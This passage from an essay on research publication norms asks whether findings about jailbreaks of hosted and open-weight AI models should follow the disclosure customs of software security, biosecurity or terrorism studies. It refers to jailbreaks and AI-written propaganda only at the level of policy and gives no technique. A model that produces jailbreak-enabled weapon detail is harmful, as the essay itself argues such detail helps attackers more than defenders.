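Bostrom raises concerns that the rule leaves out. He argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information may be much larger. He also describes a "norm hazard", in which scholars who allow themselves convenient exceptions to telling the truth openly may weaken a fragile norm that everyone relies on. No single paper causes much of this damage, so a rule applied to one detail at a time will not account for it. Researchers can limit the damage by saying what they withheld and why, as Danzig and colleagues did with the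 sarin appendix.

### Are software security and biosecurity better models?

For jailbreaks of hosted models, software security is a better source of publication norms than terrorism studies, and many AI researchers would look there first. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that developers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, which favours publication after a short delay. Developers of hosted models can do the same, although blocking one prompt may leave similar ones working.

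Biosecurity is a better guide to findings about weapons. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous does not necessarily help anyone make a vaccine, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted vaccines for decades. They also note that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would not help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, publishing a model's detailed answer about a weapon would help an attacker far more than a defender, who mainly needs to know that the model can give such answers.

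Like locks, open-weight models can be hard to fix once they are in use. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices, hotels and apartment buildings. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the systems one building at a time. He had followed the publication customs of computer security, where flaws are easier to fix.

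Aitel disagreed with Swire that computer security and physical security are fundamentally alike, arguing that people would notice if someone stole a chair but might not know if someone hacked their computer. That difference is real, but it doesn't determine whether publication helps. Shapiro and Siegel describe a study of fingerprint checks at the American border by Lawrence Wein, who also wrote the milk paper, and Manas Baveja. Using public data, they found a weakness that terrorists could exploit and proposed a change that would work even if terrorists knew all about it. The government adopted a version. Like a hosted model, the physical border had a central owner who could repair it, while an open-weight model, though digital, has no such owner.

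Terrorism studies adds evidence about attackers. Software researchers can show that a flaw is exploitable, and biologists that a change makes a virus spread more easily, but these results don't show who would want to use them, whether those people would read the paper, or what else would stop them. Captured files, interviews and failed plots give at least partial answers, which researchers need to estimate how much publishing a paper would raise the chance of an attack. Al-Qaeda's biological programme, for instance, had a reading list but no dangerous strain, so a willing supplier would have helped it much more than another general article.

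Terrorism researchers also have experience with propaganda, which has no close equivalent in software flaws or viruses. Once an AI-written recruitment message has persuaded someone, a software update can't undo it. Researchers who study such messages can learn more from the arrangements at Jihadology and the Norwegian repository than from a ninety-day deadline for fixing software.
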